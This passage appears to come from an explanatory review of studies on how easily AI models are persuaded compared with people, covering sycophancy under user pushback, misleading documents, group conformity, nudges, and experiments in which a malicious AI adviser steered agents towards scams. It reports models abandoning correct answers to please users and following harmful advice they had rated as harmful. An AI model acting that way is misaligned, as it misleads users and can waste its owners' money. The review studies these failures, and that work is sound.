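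The vote estimates in the table also depend on the assumptions that nobody else would have persuaded the same people and that the effect lasts until election day. Hackenburg and colleagues call for research on how often conversations with AI displace other persuasion, and for whom, because without it we can't estimate the effect on society from the effect per conversation.

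## Are AI systems easier to persuade than people are?

People now use AI systems to shop, write software and manage email. A seller who can talk an AI assistant into overpaying doesn't need to persuade its owner, so it matters how easily AI systems can be persuaded.

Researchers have mostly studied four ways of influencing an LLM's answers. Suppose a user asks an LLM for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If the LLM answers correctly and the user insists that it is wrong, the LLM may give up the correct answer. If the user says at the start that they think the capital is Sydney, the LLM may agree. Researchers call agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy sycophancy, and many also use the word for giving up a correct answer. If most of the other AI agents in a group answer Sydney, the LLM may follow them, which is called conformity. The LLM may also repeat a mistake from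 a document it was given.

An AI system should often change its answer when a user disagrees, because users are sometimes right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), a paper on how sycophancy emerges during training, therefore separately measures changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

### Pushback on recent models

Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, put 200 questions to eight LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. They switched off the reasoning that these models can do before they reply. After the LLM's first answer, a scripted user pressed it three times to accept a different one. On questions with a known answer, the user was always wrong.

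| Subject | LLM ended up endorsing the user's answer |
|---|---|
| Well-established facts | 1.3% |
| Logic puzzles in which one clue refutes the user's answer | 6.4% |
| Contested policies | 13.1% |
| Logic puzzles in which it takes at least four clues | 29.7% |
| Personal choices | 77.0% |

Much of the yielding on hard puzzles came when LLMs couldn't solve them. LLMs gave way in 35.5% of those conversations, compared with only 3.5% when they could solve the puzzle. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna had given way on hard puzzles 19.2% and 12.5% of the time, respectively, but neither did so once the researchers set reasoning to the maximum. The low figure for policies is harder to interpret, because developers train LLMs to stay neutral on policies, and a neutral LLM may have no firm view to defend.

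Older results look much worse. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), LLMs agreed with a user's incorrect opinion 63.7% of the time on average. The two studies used different questions, so comparing them doesn't measure how much models have improved, but the older figure is a poor guide to how recent models handle simple facts.

False claims in a supplied text seem to mislead models more effectively than a user's insistence does. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six models on questions that each had answered correctly unaided. Adding a text with a relevant false claim led them to the wrong answer 75% of the time. Users who supply a document usually want the model to rely on it, so the models may sometimes have been obeying the user rather than believing the claim. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger models in one family were generally less resistant to misleading material in the prompt.

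### Giving people and AI the same material

These figures don't show whether people would have held out longer. Few researchers have given people and LLMs the same material, and their results are mixed.

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from r/ChangeMyView, the forum on which OpenAI based its persuasion test. In each pair, one reply had changed the original poster's mind and the other had not. Eight LLMs, including GPT-5.5, played the poster and judged whether each reply had changed their view. The models agreed with the real posters only slightly more often than chance.

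Half the replies had persuaded the original poster, so the human success rate was 50% by design. The published error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. Gemini therefore looks much easier to persuade than people, and GLM much harder. But when the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction instead of playing the poster, it predicted that only about 20% of the same replies would succeed. Gemini's score depended so heavily on the instructions that it is weak evidence of how easily arguments change the model's own answers.

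An experiment on advice gives firmer evidence, though it tested old models. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapted a game in which two players estimate how many more blue circles than yellow ones a picture contains. One player gets easy pictures, and the other gets hard ones with the same answers. The second player makes a guess, then sees either the first player's advice or an answer "spied" from them. In the original experiment, people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also trusted advice less than spied answers. But when told to reason step by step, they moved more than 60% of the way in three of the four cases.

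The LLMs were therefore easier to influence, but this may have been reasonable. Their first guesses were right 18% to 44% of the time, compared with 55% for people, and a player who is often wrong should rely more on someone with easier pictures.

LLMs also seem to respond more than people to nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (2025) compared people and LLMs on the same decision task and found that the LLMs overreacted to default options and suggestions. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026), preselecting one of two products raised how often AI agents picked it from 50% to about 92%. With more reasoning, they still picked it 86% of the time. Accepting a default is closer to compliance than to persuasion, since nobody has offered the agent a reason.

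Conformity is the one area where LLMs look harder to influence than people. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer, and went along with the group about 32% of the time. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) showed 12 LLMs seven identical wrong answers to questions from nine sets, one of them a text version of Asch's task. The LLMs conformed 13.3% of the time, or 6.7% when told to reason first.

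The setting could explain much of this gap. Asch's participants had to contradict people sitting in the same room, whereas the LLMs only read a list. Conformity in LLMs may also have a different cause. One ally who gives the right answer cuts conformity in people to about 5.5%, much as two rebellious "teachers" cut obedience in Milgram's experiments. When Soffer and colleagues told the LLMs that the majority belonged to their own group, an ally from that group made almost no difference (16.4%, versus 16.7% without one). With an ally from another group, conformity rose to 21.4%.

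*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, 2026) tested newer models from the GPT-6, Claude 5.5 and Gemini 4 families, among others. Each model chose a word to complete a sentence 100 times alone and 100 times after reading the choices of up to ten other "participants". The model's use of the group's word rose by an average of 49 percentage points when all ten chose a word it sometimes used itself, but didn't change when they chose one with a very different meaning. The models were therefore most suggestible when more than one answer was reasonable, which is also when following others does the least harm.

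Rajasekaran and Vasileiou think social pressure has no meaningful equivalent for an LLM, but *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026) suggests otherwise. It found that LLMs, like people, could conform more when others would evaluate them later or when the relationship would continue, though the effects varied greatly between models.

### Do LLMs notice a persuader's motive?

People discount advice from someone who profits if they take it. To test whether LLMs do the same, Wu and colleagues had them rate products recommended by 16 speakers, who ranged from strangers to loved ones and received different payments for the recommendation. The ratings from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two other leading models had correlations above 0.9 with people's ratings. Ratings from models designed for reasoning correlated less closely, from 0.86 for o1 down to 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1.

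A high correlation means that LLMs and people ranked the speakers in a similar order. It doesn't show that the two groups were equally easy to influence, because an LLM could trust every speaker 20 points more than people do and still have a perfect correlation.

The researchers then used 300 real sponsorship messages from YouTube videos, with the brand names removed. Here the LLMs' ratings of the products were only weakly related to how trustworthy they thought each channel was or how much they thought it gained from the deal. The ratings' correlation with a model of rational judgement was below 0.2. Reminding the LLMs to consider the channel's motives raised the correlation, but never above about 0.31. No people rated these advertisements, so we don't know whether people would have done better.

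More recent models have similar trouble when they have to act on advice. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) gave six LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, 24 tasks based on real scams, malware sites and software vulnerabilities. In one type of task, the LLM had to find the best deal among several online listings, one of which was a scam. GPT-5 played an adviser that had the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead the LLM.

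The LLMs succeeded about 71% of the time with no adviser, 91% with a helpful one and 31% with a malicious one. Bad advice changed their success rate about twice as much as good advice did, but the rate could also fall further than it could rise. Good advice achieved about 69% of the largest possible improvement, and bad advice caused about 57% of the largest possible loss. By that measure the LLMs responded somewhat more to good advice, though a vigilant target would have ignored far more of the bad advice.

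When Robinson and colleagues asked the LLMs to rate the advised action before taking it, the LLMs reliably rated harmful actions lower than helpful ones. However, they didn't consistently use this judgement when deciding whether to follow the advice.

LLMs and people seem about equally good at simple lie detection. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) found that LLMs were right 54.6% of the time, compared with an average of 54% for people.

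### A changed answer may not be a changed belief

Persuasion is even harder to tell from compliance in an LLM than in a person, partly because an LLM can give different answers to the same prompt even when nobody has argued with it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this in 11 models by replaying each conversation without the user's objection but with the request to answer again. On some arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time without any objection.

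Even after subtracting changes like these, one score can't describe how persuadable a model is, because the effect depends on the question and on how the user challenges the answer. On moral questions, GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points when a user stated the opposite opinion and by 4.7 when the user only questioned its answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved less when the user stated the opposite opinion (13.1 points) than when the user only questioned its answer (21.7 points). The effect of stating an opinion was also about 40 points larger on questions where a model was already unsure than on questions it always answered the same way.

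Training also makes LLMs agreeable, because developers use people's ratings of replies and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. "You're right, I apologise" may therefore be closer to politeness than to a change of mind. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested how deeply small LLMs accept false facts given to them in the prompt. When an ordinary model went along with a false fact, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Its internal activity also contained more signs of words such as "false" and "wrong" than when the prompt contained no false fact. Both results suggest that the model followed the claim without deeply believing it.

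An LLM may have no single quantity that corresponds to how strongly it believes something. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) compared four measures of confidence in small LLMs. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, stated less confidence as the conversation went on, even when the user had only repeated the question. The probability it assigned to the words of its answer often rose at the same time. A researcher could therefore report that the same message had raised or lowered the model's confidence, depending on the measure.

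Seeing its earlier answer can make an LLM less likely to change it, even though the LLM has nothing lasting at stake. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, gave LLMs advice that supposedly came from another LLM of known accuracy. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it could not.

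They also compared its reactions with the mathematically correct ones. Suppose a model is 80% confident in one of two answers, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time chooses the other. Its confidence should fall to:

(0.8 × 0.3) ÷ (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 63%

That is a drop of about 17 points. With its first answer hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice about 2.6 times as strongly as it should have, so in this example its confidence would fall to about 37% and it would switch sides. It gave supporting advice roughly the right weight. The same model was therefore too resistant to change when it could see its earlier answer and no advice, but too easily swayed when its answer was hidden and the advice disagreed.

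Finally, an LLM without a memory feature starts each conversation afresh, so a persuader's effect on it lasts only until the conversation ends. Memory features change this and can make a model more agreeable. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a stored user profile was associated with increases in agreement of 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

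### A paired experiment

A fair test would try to persuade people and AI systems in the same way. Both would answer the same questions, ideally new ones that the AI systems could not have seen in training. Half the targets would then talk with a persuader arguing for a different answer, and the rest would have a neutral conversation. All of them would then answer the questions again.

A fair comparison needs people and LLMs that start out equally confident, because both have more reason to yield when they are unsure. Researchers can estimate an LLM's confidence by asking it the same question many times in separate conversations, but this wouldn't work with a person, who would remember being asked before. They could instead ask both how confident they are and check the responses against accuracy. If people who say "80%" are right 70% of the time, their answers should be compared with LLM answers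 that also have a 70% chance of being right, whatever confidence the LLM states.

The same persuaders should try to persuade both people and LLMs by text, without being told which is which, because they may argue differently if they know the target is an AI. The LLM would have to write at about human length and speed to avoid being identified. Human targets could earn a bonus for correct answers, and the LLM could be told to prioritize accuracy over pleasing anyone. Researchers would also need to test several LLMs to draw conclusions about AI systems in general.

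Someone other than the persuader would ask the questions again later, which for people could mean a week afterwards. An LLM with no memory would show no lasting effect in a new conversation, because it would have no record of the first one. Researchers could therefore test a version with memory, and also have a neutral person return to the question later in the original conversation. They could also ask both people and LLMs a related question, such as an estimate that depends on the disputed fact, to see whether they were using the new answer or only repeating it.

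The results might look like this invented example:

| Target | Gave the persuader's answer after a neutral chat | Gave it after persuasion | Persuasive effect | Effect at the later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10% | 35% | 25 pp | 15 pp |
| AI system | 20% | 42% | 22 pp | 3 pp |

The AI system gave the persuader's answer more often than people did, so without control groups it would have seemed easier to persuade. The control groups show that the difference came from answers it would have given anyway, and the later test suggests that it mostly complied without changing its view. Which measure matters depends on what the AI system is for. An assistant that agrees to an inflated price has spent its owner's money, even if it would value the item correctly an hour later.
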